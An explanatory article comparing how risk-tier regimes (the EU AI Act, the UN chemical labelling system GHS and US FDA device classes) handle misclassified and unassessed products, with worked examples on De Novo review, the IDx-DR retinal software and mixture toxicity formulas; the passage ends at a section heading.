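# Misclassified and unassessed systems in tiered AI oversight: default tiers, underclassification and reclassification

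## Risk tiers and the ways a system can miss the right one

A risk tier determines which legal duties apply to a product or system. Governments have long sorted chemicals and medical devices this way, and the European Union now does the same with artificial intelligence. A product in the top tier may need official approval before anyone can sell it, while one in the bottom tier may carry almost no duties. A system is underclassified when it is placed, by mistake or on purpose, in a lower tier than the rule's criteria require, and overclassified when it is placed in a higher one. An unassessed system has never gone through the classification procedure, so any tier that applies to it does so by default.

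### Why regulators use tiers

The most obvious reason is a shortage of inspectors. Testing every product and business all the time is neither achievable nor desirable, according to *Regulating for effectiveness*, a review by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) of rule-making in its mostly wealthy member countries. Public bodies lack the resources, and many of the checks would burden firms needlessly. Twelve member countries require their inspectorates to use risk criteria, and another 17 allow it.

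Tiers also keep a broad law from burdening everyone equally. Gasiola's *Rebuilding the pyramid* derives the tiers of the EU AI Act, the Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, from the principle of proportionality, which forbids legislators to impose heavier burdens than their aim needs. The Act's definition of an AI system covers a great deal of harmless software, so imposing the same duties on all of it would be disproportionate. *Risk levels*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, classes the vast majority of AI applications as harmless, including email spam filters and personalised product suggestions.

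The drawback of this arrangement is that every duty depends on an earlier decision about the system's tier. Even a well-drafted requirement to manage the risks of high-risk systems has no practical effect on a system that its maker has classified as minimal-risk.

Agencies often use tiers to direct inspections as well. In *When risk-based regulation aims low*, Black and Baldwin (2012) concluded from work with the environmental regulators of the United Kingdom and Ireland that "low risk" in such agencies means "low priority". With some exceptions, the agencies used the same tools on low-risk sites as on high-risk ones, only less often or less intensively. An underclassified site therefore gets fewer of the visits that might reveal the error. Tiers can also depend on factors other than danger. Black and Baldwin note that an agency may define only as many high risks as it has the resources to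 manage, and that an agency which charges high-risk firms more has a motive to move firms into higher tiers.

### Three regimes

The EU AI Act covers nearly every kind of AI system, and the European Commission's *AI Act* page presents it as a pyramid of four levels. The top level contains nine banned practices, including social scoring and, from December 2026, systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent. The next level is high-risk systems, which companies may sell only if they meet requirements such as a working risk management system. A system is high-risk if it falls under EU product-safety law, for instance as a safety component in robot-assisted surgery, or if it has a use listed in the Act's Annex III, such as sorting job applicants' CVs. Below this are a "limited-risk" level with transparency duties and a minimal-risk level with almost no duties. Gasiola objects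 to this picture because the transparency duties apply alongside the tiers and can cover high-risk systems too. The high-risk duties do not apply yet. Amendments that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them, and the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) now gives 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. Most of the evidence on how tiers fail in practice will therefore have to come from older regimes for some time.

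The Globally Harmonized System of Classification and Labelling of Chemicals (GHS) is a United Nations scheme that countries write into their own law. A hazard class names a kind of danger, such as flammability or cancer, and a hazard category grades severity within that class (United Nations, 2024). Oral acute toxicity has five categories and flammable liquids have four, with Category 1 the most severe. The GHS is less like a single scale than the other two regimes, because one substance can belong to several classes at once and category numbers are not comparable across classes. Classification determines the contents of the safety data sheet and the label, including the signal word, "Danger" or "Warning". National authorities decide other duties, such as limits on workers' exposure. Countries may also leave out whole classes, though one that adopts a given category should adopt every more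 severe category in the same class. The scheme uses existing data and does not itself require new tests on health effects. The UN revises it regularly, and CIRS Group's *Breaking! The 11th Revised Edition of the UN GHS Officially Released* (2025) describes the most recent edition.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts medical devices into three classes by how much control is needed to reasonably assure that they are safe and effective. The FDA's *Classify Your Medical Device* lists about 1,700 generic types of device in 16 medical specialties. Class I devices face general controls, such as company registration and injury reports. Class II can add special controls, such as performance standards or particular labelling. Class III covers devices that sustain life, many implants and other devices with a potential for unreasonable harm, and it generally requires FDA approval before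 sale. *How is My Medical Device Classified?*, a set of undated training slides by Piermatteo, puts 35% of devices in class I, 53% in class II and 9% in class III, with 3% unclassified. A new device that matches no existing type automatically starts in class III.

### Hazard and risk

A hazard is what a thing can do; risk also takes account of whether anyone is in its way. The United Nations text gives the relation as a simple formula:

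hazard × exposure = risk

The GHS sorts chemicals mainly by hazard. A corrosive acid is in the same category in a sealed drum as in an open bucket because its capacity to burn skin is the same, although the risk to people nearby is very different. There are exceptions, such as the annex on labelling consumer products by the likelihood of injury.

The AI Act and the FDA classify systems mainly by risk, which depends on use. The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. A program that ranks texts is high-risk if an employer uses it to sort CVs and minimal-risk if a shop uses it to suggest products, though the code may be almost identical. Purpose can even determine whether a system is banned. The Act prohibits emotion recognition in the workplace except for medical or safety reasons. For medical devices, the type of device also matters. The Piermatteo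 slides show a manual stethoscope in class I and an electronic one in class II, under the same regulation.

The difference matters when borrowing from chemical law. A hazard category is wrong when the evidence about the substance is missing or mistaken. A risk tier can be wrong for that reason too, but also because the maker misdescribed the system's use or because customers later found another use for it.

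### Who assigns the tier

Every tier assignment depends on two decisions, which different people may make. The first sets the line between tiers, and the second determines which side of it a particular product falls on.

Legislators set the boundaries between risk tiers in the AI Act, and the European Commission can add to or modify the list of high-risk uses. The provider usually makes the first decision about which tier its own system belongs in. A provider is whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and then markets it or puts it into service under their own name. Gasiola calls the legislator's assessment abstract because it deals with general features of a kind of system, and the company's concrete because it deals with one product in its setting. The company's assessment can correct a boundary that is too coarse for a particular case, but it also makes the process more opaque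 to the regulator.

The FDA classifies devices by type. The maker normally searches the agency's database for the type that fits, and can pay for a formal answer if none clearly does. According to its text, the GHS is "designed to permit self-classification", meaning that the company that makes or sells a product classifies it.

An independent third party could also assign products to tiers, or check the maker's choice. The argument for this is that the maker, who knows the product best, also has the most to gain from a low tier. None of the three regimes relies on a third party for the first assignment. The closest example in Black and Baldwin is a scheme in England and Wales in which third parties audited farms for the environmental regulator.

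### Five routes to a gap

Some systems are never assessed. The maker may not have heard of the law, or may not think of the product as AI. Under the AI Act such a system is hard to tell from a harmless one, because the minimal-risk category holds everything outside the higher levels. A CV-sorting tool that nobody has assessed is still high-risk in law, but until someone notices, its maker and users will probably treat it as minimal-risk, like a spam filter.

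In other cases, someone assesses the system but lacks evidence about the risk. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, give the example of an AI system that helps someone make a bioweapon, an event too rare or too far in the future for anyone to measure its frequency. An assessor who only counts past cases will put the probability at zero, while one who starts from a prior estimate, as Bayesian statisticians do, will put it above zero. The two could therefore assign the system to different tiers using the same data.

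Honest mistakes are possible even with good evidence, because the criteria leave room for them. Much depends on what the assessor counts as an event. Suppose a chatbot gives harmful advice in one conversation in a million and holds ten million conversations a year. The probability per conversation looks negligible, yet about ten people a year can expect to get harmful advice. How to combine probability with severity is just as open. One method is expected risk, which multiplies the probability of each possible harm by its severity and adds up the results:

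expected risk = Σ P(E) × s(E)

In an invented example, one system has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a harm with a severity score of 1,000, so its expected risk is 1. A second system has an even chance of causing a harm that scores 10, so its expected risk is 5. If the threshold for the high tier is an expected risk of 2, only the second system falls in that tier. An assessor who screens for severity first, and considers probability only for harms scoring above 100, would instead pick out only the first. Gasiola and colleagues argue that the AI Act implies the severity-first approach, but they found no method for calculating risk in the Commission's impact assessment or in its 2025 guidelines on banned practices.

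The same looseness helps a company that chooses a low tier first and then looks for a way to justify it, which Gasiola and colleagues call "risk hacking". For instance, a provider that counts only observed harms has a reason to collect as little data as possible, since unrecorded harms have an estimated probability of zero. Any scheme in which duties increase with the tier gives companies an incentive to seek a low one.

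Finally, a tier can be right when it is assigned and wrong a few years later. Some of the low-risk sites in Black and Baldwin were low-risk only because somebody managed them well, and managers can leave or grow careless. Small risks can also add up. One farm that lets a little effluent into a river does little harm, but thousands of them may poison it, and an agency that scores each farm separately can miss the change. AI systems seem at least as prone to outdated classifications, since a provider can update the software and customers can put it to new uses without a new product entering the market. The remedy is reclassification, which moves a product or a whole product type to another tier.

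These routes should be kept separate because they need different remedies. Clearer criteria will not help regulators find a system whose maker never read them, and a heavy fine for cheating will not help when test data is missing.

### How the losses multiply

Modest failure rates add up quickly. Suppose 100 systems belong in the high tier and their makers put 80 of them through the procedure. Of those 80, 85% are placed in the correct tier, and the other 15% are placed too low, whether for lack of evidence, by mistake or on purpose. If 90% of the correct placements are still current when a regulator looks, only about 61 of the 100 systems have been through the procedure and have a correct, current placement.

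| Stage | Rate | Systems left | Systems lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belong in the high tier | – | 100 | – |
| Assessed | 80% | 80 | 20 |
| Placed correctly | 85% | 68 | 12 |
| Still current | 90% | about 61 | about 7 |

Coverage is the product of the three rates, 0.80 × 0.85 × 0.90, or about 61%. Although each rate is at least 80%, nearly four in ten of the dangerous systems are not held to the duties meant for them. Improving the weakest stage raises coverage most: increasing the share assessed to 95% would raise it to about 73%, while increasing the share still current to 95% would raise it only to about 65%.

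The sum assumes that an unassessed system falls into a low tier. If the default were the high tier, and regulators could enforce it, the 20 unassessed systems would count as covered, bringing the covered total to about 81. Coverage also doesn't guarantee compliance, because a company can accept the right tier and then neglect its duties. A real regulator does not know the starting figure of 100. It can count the systems in its high tier, but to learn how many are missing, it has to search the products outside that tier.

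### The cost of aiming too high

Moving doubtful systems up a tier creates its own problems, because harmless systems are so numerous that even a small error rate can overload the top tier. Suppose the invented example had another 900 low-risk systems and 5% of them landed in the high tier by mistake. Those 45 systems would join the 61 that belong there, so about four in ten products in the high tier would be there needlessly. Their makers would pay for paperwork and wait longer to sell. Black and Baldwin describe an agency's resources as close to a zero-sum game, so inspecting those 45 systems would leave inspectors less time to examine the dangerous ones or search for missing ones.

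A tier that includes harmless products also creates pressure to narrow it. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*, a report on the political deal behind the 2026 amendments, describes how negotiators narrowed the term "safety component". AI functions that only assist users or optimise performance will no longer bring a product into the high-risk tier automatically, if their failure creates no danger to health or safety. This may well be a sensible correction, but it means that somebody, probably the maker in most cases, must correctly judge whether a failure would be dangerous.

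## Placing unknown products in the strictest tier: US medical devices

A regulator that cannot assess every product still has to decide which rules apply to unassessed ones. In 1976, the US Congress placed new kinds of medical device in the strictest tier, class III, by default. The effects of this default since then have depended heavily on how hard it has been to move devices to a lower class.

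### How a new device lands in class III

The rule is section 513(f)(1) of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which appears in the U.S. Code's *Classification of devices intended for human use*. To take an invented example, suppose a company develops a wound dressing that changes colour when bacteria multiply under it, and that no such product exists. The rule applies to the dressing as follows:

1. No company sold the dressing in the United States before 28 May 1976, so it starts in class III.
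2. It leaves class III if it belongs to a known type of device and is "substantially equivalent" to a device of that type. A known type is one that was on sale before that date, or one that the FDA has since placed in class I or II.
3. If it fits no known type, it stays in class III until the FDA issues an order placing it in class I or II.

None of these steps involves judging how dangerous a device is. The FDA's guidance for makers, *De Novo Classification Process (Evaluation of Automatic Class III Designation)* (2021), states that a new type of device goes into class III "regardless of the level of risk" it poses.

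The ordinary criteria for the three classes would often give a different result. They place a device in class III only if the available information is too thin to show that lighter controls would suffice and the device also supports life, is of substantial importance to health or carries a potential unreasonable risk. If the information is thin but the device has none of those features, the criteria place it in class I, the lightest class. A new type of device that appears harmless therefore starts in class III but moves to class I once someone applies the criteria, even if the information about it is still thin.

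Most devices placed in class III automatically should eventually move to a lower class. *Beyond the 510(k)* (Aboy, Crespo and Stern, 2024) reports that moderate-risk devices make up 99% of all those the FDA has regulated. New types may be riskier than the average device, but most of them probably don't need the strictest controls.

### Clearance by similarity and approval on evidence

Most makers who need the FDA's permission use the 510(k) route. The maker notifies the agency before selling the device and names a predicate, an existing device that the new one resembles. The FDA must then find that the two have the same intended use. If their technological characteristics differ, it must also find that the differences raise no new questions of safety and effectiveness, and that data show the new device to be as safe and effective as one already on the market.

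The colour-changing dressing would probably fail this test. It covers a wound as an ordinary dressing does, but it also gives a kind of diagnosis. This raises a question that ordinary dressings don't, because a false all-clear could delay treatment.

The 510(k) comparison can show that a device is about as safe as its predicate, but not how safe the predicate was. The FDA also generally judges intended use from the label the maker proposes, which gives the maker some control over the comparison. However, the maker cannot use a device that the FDA has removed from the market as a predicate.

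Premarket approval requires the maker to show that the device itself is safe and effective. The U.S. Code's *Premarket approval* requires an approved application for any device in class III by default, unless an exemption applies. The evidence normally comes from well-controlled investigations, including clinical trials where appropriate, though the FDA may accept other valid scientific evidence. A class III device sold without approval is legally "adulterated", so the FDA does not have to prove that it has hurt anyone before acting against it.

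Few products take this route. The FDA's *Quarterly Update on Medical Device Performance Goals* (2026) counts 88 applications in fiscal year 2025, including requests for major changes to approved devices, against 3,966 submissions under 510(k). (The FDA's fiscal year starts in the preceding October.)

### The De Novo exit

In 1997 Congress created another way out of class III for novel devices of low or moderate risk. The FDA calls it De Novo classification because the agency evaluates the device anew, under the ordinary criteria. Congress wanted to save the agency and companies the expense of full approval where lighter controls would be enough.

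At first, a maker could file a De Novo request only after submitting a 510(k) and having the FDA reject it for lack of an equivalent device, and it had to file within 30 days of the rejection. Makers of truly new devices thus had to prepare an application that they expected to fail. In 2012, Congress allowed direct requests, without a prior 510(k). It also dropped the 30-day limit in 2016, but this made little difference because most makers were already filing directly. The law firm Hogan Lovells (2018) found that about 97% of requests since 2015 had been direct.

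A request can succeed only if no legally marketed device could serve as a predicate. The maker must also show that general controls, or general and special controls together, give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness, and that the probable benefits outweigh the probable risks. The FDA's *De Novo Classification Request*, the agency's page for applicants, lists what to send:

- a description of the device, its intended use and its conditions of use
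- the class the maker recommends, with reasons
- laboratory data, and clinical data where relevant
- a comparison of probable benefits and risks

The maker must also identify the known risks to health and match each with a measure that reduces it. If it recommends class II, it has to draft the special controls itself. For the dressing, these might include a test of how often the colour change misses an infection, and a label instruction to see a doctor if the wound gets worse, whatever colour the dressing shows. The FDA estimates that the paperwork takes 182 hours on average.

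The agency first checks within 15 days that the request is complete. It then searches for existing devices of the same type, because the maker would have to return to the 510(k) route if there were a likely predicate. If the agency finds none, reviewers examine the evidence. They can pause the review to ask for more, and the request lapses if the maker doesn't answer in full within 180 days.

If the FDA grants the request, the maker can start selling at once. The agency also writes a regulation that defines the new device type, gives its class and lists any special controls. The device can then serve as a predicate, so the next company with a colour-changing dressing can file a 510(k). If a rival's own De Novo request is under review at the time, the FDA declines it and tells the rival that a predicate now exists, so the rival can file a 510(k) too. If the FDA declines a request for lack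 of evidence, the device stays in class III and the maker may not sell it. The maker can gather more data and try again, or apply for premarket approval.

### Requests, waiting times and fees

Hardly anyone used the original De Novo process. Mondaq's *Variable De Novo Review Metrics Plan Ahead* counts 76 completed requests in the first 15 years, or about five a year. Requests the FDA received in fiscal 2009 took 651 days on average, presumably not counting the time spent on the 510(k) submission that had to fail first.

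After 2012 the average number of grants rose from 5 to about 29 a year, according to FDA Law Blog's *Long Time Passing* (2024), a post by lawyers who advise device makers. *FDA's De Novo Program Gains Momentum* (Mulero, 2019) reported a record 44 grants in 2018, and FDA Law Blog counted 48 in 2023. The average wait fell to 186 days for requests received in fiscal 2013. The reform probably doesn't explain the whole drop, since the average had already fallen to 386 days for requests from fiscal 2011, most of which came in well before the law changed. The average wait later rose again, to 369 days for requests from fiscal 2021.

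The FDA's figures to the end of June 2026 give this picture of recent years:

| Fiscal year | Received | Accepted for review | Granted | Declined | Withdrawn or deleted | Average total days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 96 | 83 | 37 | 18 | 28 | 270 |
| 2024 | 78 | 72 | 29 | 18 | 25 | 248 |
| 2025 | 68 | 62 | 28 | 7 | 15 | 278 |

Twelve requests from fiscal 2025 were still awaiting a decision, so the last row will change.

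The statute allows the FDA 120 days to decide a request. The agency's fee agreement with the industry sets a looser goal of 150 days, not counting time spent waiting for the maker's answers. The FDA met that goal for 94%, 99% and 92% of the requests from these three years that it decided, against a target of 70%. Makers still wait eight or nine months, because their own replies take up about half of the total time. 510(k)s from the same years took a little over 140 days on average.

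A De Novo request is also much less likely to succeed. The FDA granted 45% of the requests it accepted from fiscal 2023, while it cleared 84% of accepted 510(k) submissions. Some of this gap is expected, because a maker with no predicate has more to prove. But Mondaq suggests that applications may also be inconsistent and that people may disagree about how safe a novel device has to be. If so, some requests fail because the standards are unclear, and those failures are weak evidence against the devices.

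In the fiscal year that began in October 2026, a De Novo request costs $191,020, compared with $28,653 for a 510(k) and $636,732 for premarket approval, according to the FDA's *Medical Device User Fee Amendments (MDUFA)* page. Qualifying small businesses pay a quarter of these amounts, and 81% of those who filed De Novo requests in fiscal 2025 qualified, according to the FDA's *Medical Device User Fee Amendments FY2028-2032 (MDUFA VI)*. Under that draft agreement, fees would fall in fiscal 2028 and each maker would get a meeting in the first 30 days to explain its request to reviewers.

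### An AI device on the De Novo route

In January 2018 the company IDx asked the FDA to classify IDx-DR, software that examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. The software worked autonomously, giving a result in a primary care office without an eye doctor reading the image. No diagnostic system of that kind was on the market, so the law placed IDx-DR in class III.

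The main evidence was a trial of 900 people with diabetes and no history of the disease, described in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*. Staff in primary care clinics, trained under a standard protocol, ran the software. Specialist photographers also took more detailed images of the participants' eyes, and an independent reading centre graded them. The researchers then compared the software's results with those grades, using thresholds they had set in advance:

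| Measure | Result | 95% confidence interval | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (share of cases detected) | 87.2% | 81.8–91.2% | 85% |
| Specificity (share of people without the condition correctly cleared) | 90.7% | 88.3–92.7% | 82.5% |

The software was meant to detect retinopathy that was more than mild. It missed about one case in eight and raised a false alarm for about one in eleven people without the condition. It could produce a result for 96.1% of participants. Both main results passed their thresholds, but the confidence interval for sensitivity extends below the 85% threshold, so the true detection rate could be slightly lower than required.

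The FDA granted the request on 11 April 2018, 89 days after receiving it, according to the dates in RegDataLab's *510(k) DEN180001*. That was much faster than the average of 219 days for requests received that fiscal year, though the 89 days do not include the time needed for the trial. The agency's order, *De Novo Classification Request for IDx-DR*, placed the software in class II and created a new device type, the "retinal diagnostic software device". One of the special controls for this type requires documents that verify and validate the software, based on a comprehensive hazard analysis.

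Other companies then had systems cleared under the new device type. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* describes the clearance of a second system, EyeArt, in 2020, and Innolitics' *K221183 · Aeye Health, Inc* records the clearance of a third, AEYE-DS, through a 510(k) in November 2022. These companies did not have to argue about the class again, but they still had to produce evidence. EyeArt's maker, for example, ran its own pivotal trial.

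The same thing has happened elsewhere in medical AI. *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States* mentions device types the FDA created for software that spots lesions during colonoscopy, software that assesses lesions for cancer, and software that helps pathologists read slides. Only the first product of each type needed a De Novo request.

### How well the default works

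Under the strict default, a maker gains nothing by avoiding tests, because the FDA can decline a De Novo request for insufficient data. If unknown risks counted as low, a maker could benefit from not testing. The maker also has to do most of the work of classification, but the FDA makes the decision.

The default's effect on safety is harder to measure. The FDA declined 36 requests from fiscal 2023 and 2024, but a refusal shows only that the maker did not prove its case, and some of those devices may have been harmless. The figures also leave out companies that sold a device without approaching the agency.

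A granted request produces a written classification that others can use, which may be the system's most valuable product. However, the FDA has been slow to publish the details. It posts an order with the special controls, but these tend to be general, so later makers rely on a separate decision summary to see what evidence the first maker supplied. FDA Law Blog found summaries for only 28 of the 101 requests granted between January 2022 and August 2024. The longest delay had by then reached 822 days from the grant, and some clients of the law firm behind the blog had to guess what to submit.

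The first maker also faces a harder review than its competitors. Buenafe points out in *Factors to Consider Before Submitting a de novo Request* that followers face the easier 510(k) test, and advises companies worried about this to think carefully about the special controls they propose. Including a demanding test that the first maker has already passed can delay its rivals. The FDA reviews these proposals and can reject them, but an agency that lets the first company draft the rules for a whole product type should expect some companies to draft rules that hinder rivals.

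The clearest drawback of the default is that it delays harmless products. If the colour-changing dressing works, patients go without it for the months the request takes, and a small company may decide not to develop it. Nobody has a good estimate of this loss. In its economic analysis for the rule on these requests, *Medical Device De Novo Classification Process* (2021), the FDA counted products that arrive late or never among the social costs of regulation, but said it lacked the data to estimate the value of faster access.

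The strict default also gives makers a reason to claim that new products resemble old ones. A successful claim avoids class III, costs about a seventh as much in fees as a De Novo request and takes roughly half the time. Most new devices probably are modest variations on old ones, so the number of 510(k) submissions does not prove that makers exaggerate. Better evidence comes from before 2012, when, Buenafe reports, the De Novo process was so burdensome that FDA reviewers were often lenient with 510(k)s and cleared some novel devices by "stretching the bounds of substantial equivalence". The strict default had the reverse of its intended effect on those devices, which were compared with products they did not much resemble. After the 2012 reform made De Novo requests easier, the FDA became stricter about similarity. Some makers still choose a convenient predicate, or describe a product as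 a wellness aid to avoid device law altogether.

Making it easier to leave the strictest tier can let products onto the market on weak evidence. *Left to Their Own Devices*, a critique of the FDA's review process, describes how the company Neuronetics sought clearance for a device that stimulates the brain with magnetic pulses. The device's randomised trial had a negative result, and it failed the 510(k), which is an easier test than the De Novo process. The company then filed a De Novo request for a modified use, which it had identified by reanalysing the trial data, and the FDA let the device onto the market. Such analyses are weak evidence because anyone who divides a failed trial's patients into enough groups will probably find one that seems to benefit.

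One case cannot show how often this happens, and the FDA now declines or closes many requests. But the process is no longer limited to clearly low-risk products. Buenafe cites grants for a device that removes clots from the brain after a stroke and one that destroys prostate tissue with ultrasound. A strict default does little good if products can leave it on weak evidence, so the evidence required to move a product down matters as much as the tier it starts in.

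### What carries over to AI

The strictest-tier default already applies to AI in medical devices, and IDx-DR shows that it can work for a new kind of software. The FDA controls entry to the market, so makers of new devices know they need its permission. No agency clears most other AI systems before release, so placing every unassessed system in the top tier would create duties without stopping anyone from launching. A regulator would need another way to notice these systems, such as a register that customers have to check before they buy.

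Another obstacle is the number of requests an AI regulator might receive. The FDA received between 68 and 96 De Novo requests a year from fiscal 2023 to 2025. If an AI regulator received 2,000 a year, which is plausible because a small team can build a new product in days, it would need at least twenty times the FDA's capacity for such reviews to keep the same pace. Classifying products by type would help, because one decision can cover many later products. It would help less with AI than with devices, because device types depend on a fairly narrow intended use, such as that of a retinal scanner, while people may use the same general chatbot for tutoring and medical advice.

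AI products also change faster than the FDA classifies them. A decision takes 278 days on average, so a system updated weekly would go through about 40 versions before it was classified, and the version classified might differ a good deal from the one in the request. IDx-DR needed a new 510(k) for an update in 2021. According to Innolitics, that submission included a protocol to limit the risk of changes to the algorithm. A similar protocol could be useful well beyond medicine. A regulator could agree in advance which changes a provider may make and which tests each new version must pass, then require a new classification only for changes outside those limits.

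The test of similarity would need more care for AI systems than it gets for devices. Two AI systems can share an interface and a stated purpose but differ greatly in capability because one runs on a more capable model. If providers could avoid the strict tier by pointing to an older system with the same purpose, most would. The FDA's question about whether a technical difference raises new safety issues is a reasonable starting point, but answering it would require testing the system.

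AI rules could most easily copy the device system's treatment of evidence. A rule can require the provider to list the risks, propose a control for each and supply data, and it can treat missing data as a reason not to assign a low tier, even where no agency reviews the result before launch. It would be harder to provide a workable way out of the strictest tier from the start. Congress took 21 years to create the De Novo process and another 15 to drop the requirement that applicants first fail another application. AI providers facing a similar wait would have a strong reason to describe their new systems as old ones.

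## Leaving untested substances unlabelled: chemicals

Chemical law mostly uses the opposite default from US device law. An untested chemical starts with no hazard category and therefore no warning label. This default is built into the Globally Harmonized System (GHS), and national laws differ in how far they correct it.

### How an untested chemical avoids a label

Under the GHS, the classifier, usually the company that makes or imports the chemical, gathers the relevant hazard data, reviews them and compares them with the criteria for each hazard class. The United Nations text requires no new tests for any hazard class. The EU's regulation on classification, labelling and packaging (CLP) takes the same approach. According to the European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2022), companies classify chemicals from the available data when no binding EU-wide classification exists.

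The GHS's negotiators made this choice for practical reasons. They were combining several older systems and wanted companies to reuse data they already had instead of repeating tests on animals. The scheme also has no legal force of its own, as UNITAR's *Options for Legislation and Standard Setting to Implement the GHS* (2021) points out, so any duty to test has to come from national law.

Acute oral toxicity shows how the default works. The usual measure is the LD50, the dose that kills half the animals in a test, in milligrams per kilogram of body weight. A lower figure means a more poisonous substance:

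| Category | Oral LD50 (mg/kg) | Symbol | Signal word | Hazard statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | up to 5 | Skull and crossbones | Danger | Fatal if swallowed |
| 2 | over 5, up to 50 | Skull and crossbones | Danger | Fatal if swallowed |
| 3 | over 50, up to 300 | Skull and crossbones | Danger | Toxic if swallowed |
| 4 | over 300, up to 2,000 | Exclamation mark | Warning | Harmful if swallowed |
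| 5 | over 2,000, up to 5,000 | None | Warning | May be harmful if swallowed |

A solvent with an LD50 of 200 belongs in Category 3 and carries a skull and crossbones. If nobody has measured its LD50 and there is no other evidence of its toxicity, the same solvent carries no warning about swallowing it.

The gap is probably smallest for physical hazards such as flammability, because the GHS specifies the test methods and many of the tests are quick. It matters more for cancer and harm to reproduction, which can take years of study to detect.

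### Two meanings of a blank label

The GHS distinguishes between low hazard and missing data. In its flow chart for acute toxicity, a substance whose data show no significant hazard is "Not classified", while a substance without data is marked "Classification not possible" at the first question.

The distinction comes with sensible rules against treating missing evidence as a finding of no hazard. For skin damage, a lack of reported accidents does not justify that finding, because usually nobody knows how many people were exposed. For eye damage, a computer model that finds no warning signs in a chemical's structure is not enough either.

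In both cases, however, the label carries no symbol, signal word or hazard statement for that class, so a buyer cannot tell whether the chemical passed the tests or was never tested. *Understanding the principles of CLP regulations* (Vincent, 2025) warns against reading a missing classification as a sign of safety.

A label can also be blank because of where the product is sold. EU law uses only the first four categories of acute toxicity, so a substance with an oral LD50 of 3,000 could carry a mild warning in another country and none in the EU.

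Some official records do keep the two outcomes apart. One entry in NITE's *GHS Classification Results by the Japanese Government* lists a solid as "Not classified" as an oxidiser, because its chemical structure rules that hazard out. The same entry gives "Classification not possible" for corrosion of metals, because no suitable test exists for solids. In the EU, a company that classifies a substance in some hazard classes but not others must tell the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) why. reachonline.eu's *Obligation to notify the Agency* gives the permitted reasons:

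- there are no data
- the data are inconclusive
- the data are conclusive but do not meet the criteria

This is useful to anyone who consults the records, but a company does not have to notify a substance that it has not classified as hazardous and makes in quantities too small to require registration. Some of the least-studied chemicals can therefore be missing from the inventory as well as unlabelled.

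### Mixtures with unknown ingredients

Most chemical products are mixtures, and the GHS has a partial remedy for mixtures that contain untested ingredients. The classifier starts with test data on the whole mixture, if there are any. If not, the classifier may be able to reason from similar tested mixtures, for example when the product is a diluted version of one. Otherwise the classifier calculates the mixture's toxicity from its ingredients.

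The calculation uses an acute toxicity estimate (ATE) for each ingredient, which is its LD50 or a substitute derived from other evidence. If every relevant ingredient has one, the formula is:

100 / ATEmix = Σ (Ci / ATEi)

Here Ci is the percentage of ingredient i in the mixture. Ingredients presumed harmless, such as water and sugar, add nothing to the sum.

If an ingredient makes up at least 1% of the mixture and there is no usable information about it, the classifier leaves it out of the sum and adds a statement that x% of the mixture consists of ingredients of unknown acute toxicity. If such ingredients make up more than 10% in total, the classifier must also correct the formula:

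(100 − unknown %) / ATEmix = Σ (Ci / ATEi)

A hypothetical cleaning product contains 20% of an ingredient with an oral ATE of 80 mg/kg, 40% water and 40% of an untested ingredient.

1. The sum is 20 / 80 = 0.25, because neither the water nor the untested ingredient adds anything.
2. Without the correction, ATEmix = 100 / 0.25 = 400 mg/kg. The product falls in Category 4 and carries an exclamation mark.
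3. With the correction, ATEmix = (100 − 40) / 0.25 = 240 mg/kg. The product falls in Category 3 and carries a skull and crossbones.

The uncorrected formula treats the untested ingredient as non-toxic, like water, while the corrected one treats it as being as toxic as the rest of the product taken together. If the untested ingredient has an ATE of 240, the sum in the uncorrected formula becomes 20/80 + 40/240, or about 0.417, and 100 / 0.417 is again 240.

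There is no particular reason why an unknown ingredient should resemble the known ones. The correct category for the cleaning product depends heavily on what the ingredient turns out to be:

| True ATE of the untested 40% (mg/kg) | True ATE of the product (mg/kg) | Correct category |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 400 | 4 |
| 1,000 | 345 | 4 |
| 240 | 240 | 3 |
| 80 | 133 | 3 |
| 10 | 24 | 2 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 1 |

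Category 3 is right if the untested ingredient has an ATE between about 23 and 480. The corrected formula underclassifies the product if the ATE is lower and overclassifies it if the ATE is higher.

The correction also does nothing when the known ingredients are harmless. If a product is 60% water and 40% untested, the sum is zero, so there is no toxicity to scale up. The product gets no hazard category, and the statement about the unknown 40% is the only warning on the label, which is arguably when a buyer needs it most.

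The 10% threshold is easier to defend, because with 10% unknown the correction would lower the ATE by only a tenth. But this defence also holds only if the unknown part is about as toxic as the rest. If the unknown part is 5% of a product and has an ATE of 1, and the rest is water, the product's true ATE is 20, which puts it in Category 2.

The GHS treats an ingredient more strictly when its toxicity is partly known than when it is completely unknown. A classifier who knows an ingredient's category but not its exact LD50 must use a figure near the dangerous end of the category's range. For example, a Category 4 ingredient counts as 500 mg/kg, although the category extends to 2,000. By contrast, the GHS treats a completely unknown ingredient as having average toxicity.

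The value of the statement depends on where it appears. The UN text lets each country's authorities decide whether it goes on the label, the safety data sheet or both, or leave the choice to the supplier. EU law requires both, according to reachonline.eu's *Criteria for classification of mixtures as acutely toxic*. Where a supplier may use the data sheet alone, someone who reads only the label will not learn that part of the product is untested. A similar statement exists for harm to aquatic life but not for cancer, so an ingredient that nobody has tested for cancer is left out of that part of the classification.

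These rules come from the tenth edition of the GHS, published in 2023, and appear to be current. The United Nations' *Work of the Committee of Experts on the Transport of Dangerous Goods* (2025) lists the main changes for the eleventh edition, including a hazard class for chemicals that contribute to global warming, and does not mention the mixture formula. CIRS Group reports that draft changes for the twelfth edition, released in July 2026, concern physical hazards and precautionary statements. National law can lag behind the UN text. For example, the US workplace rule, eCFR's *Hazard communication*, mainly follows the seventh edition.

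Despite its faults, the correction gives some companies a reason to test. If the maker of the cleaning product could show that the untested 40% was harmless, the product would drop to Category 4 and lose its skull and crossbones. STLE's *The Case for Product Testing* argues that makers of industrial fluids may also benefit from testing important products, even though US rules don't require it, because calculating from ingredients can label a concentrate as corrosive to skin when it is only an irritant.

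### Three legal answers to missing data

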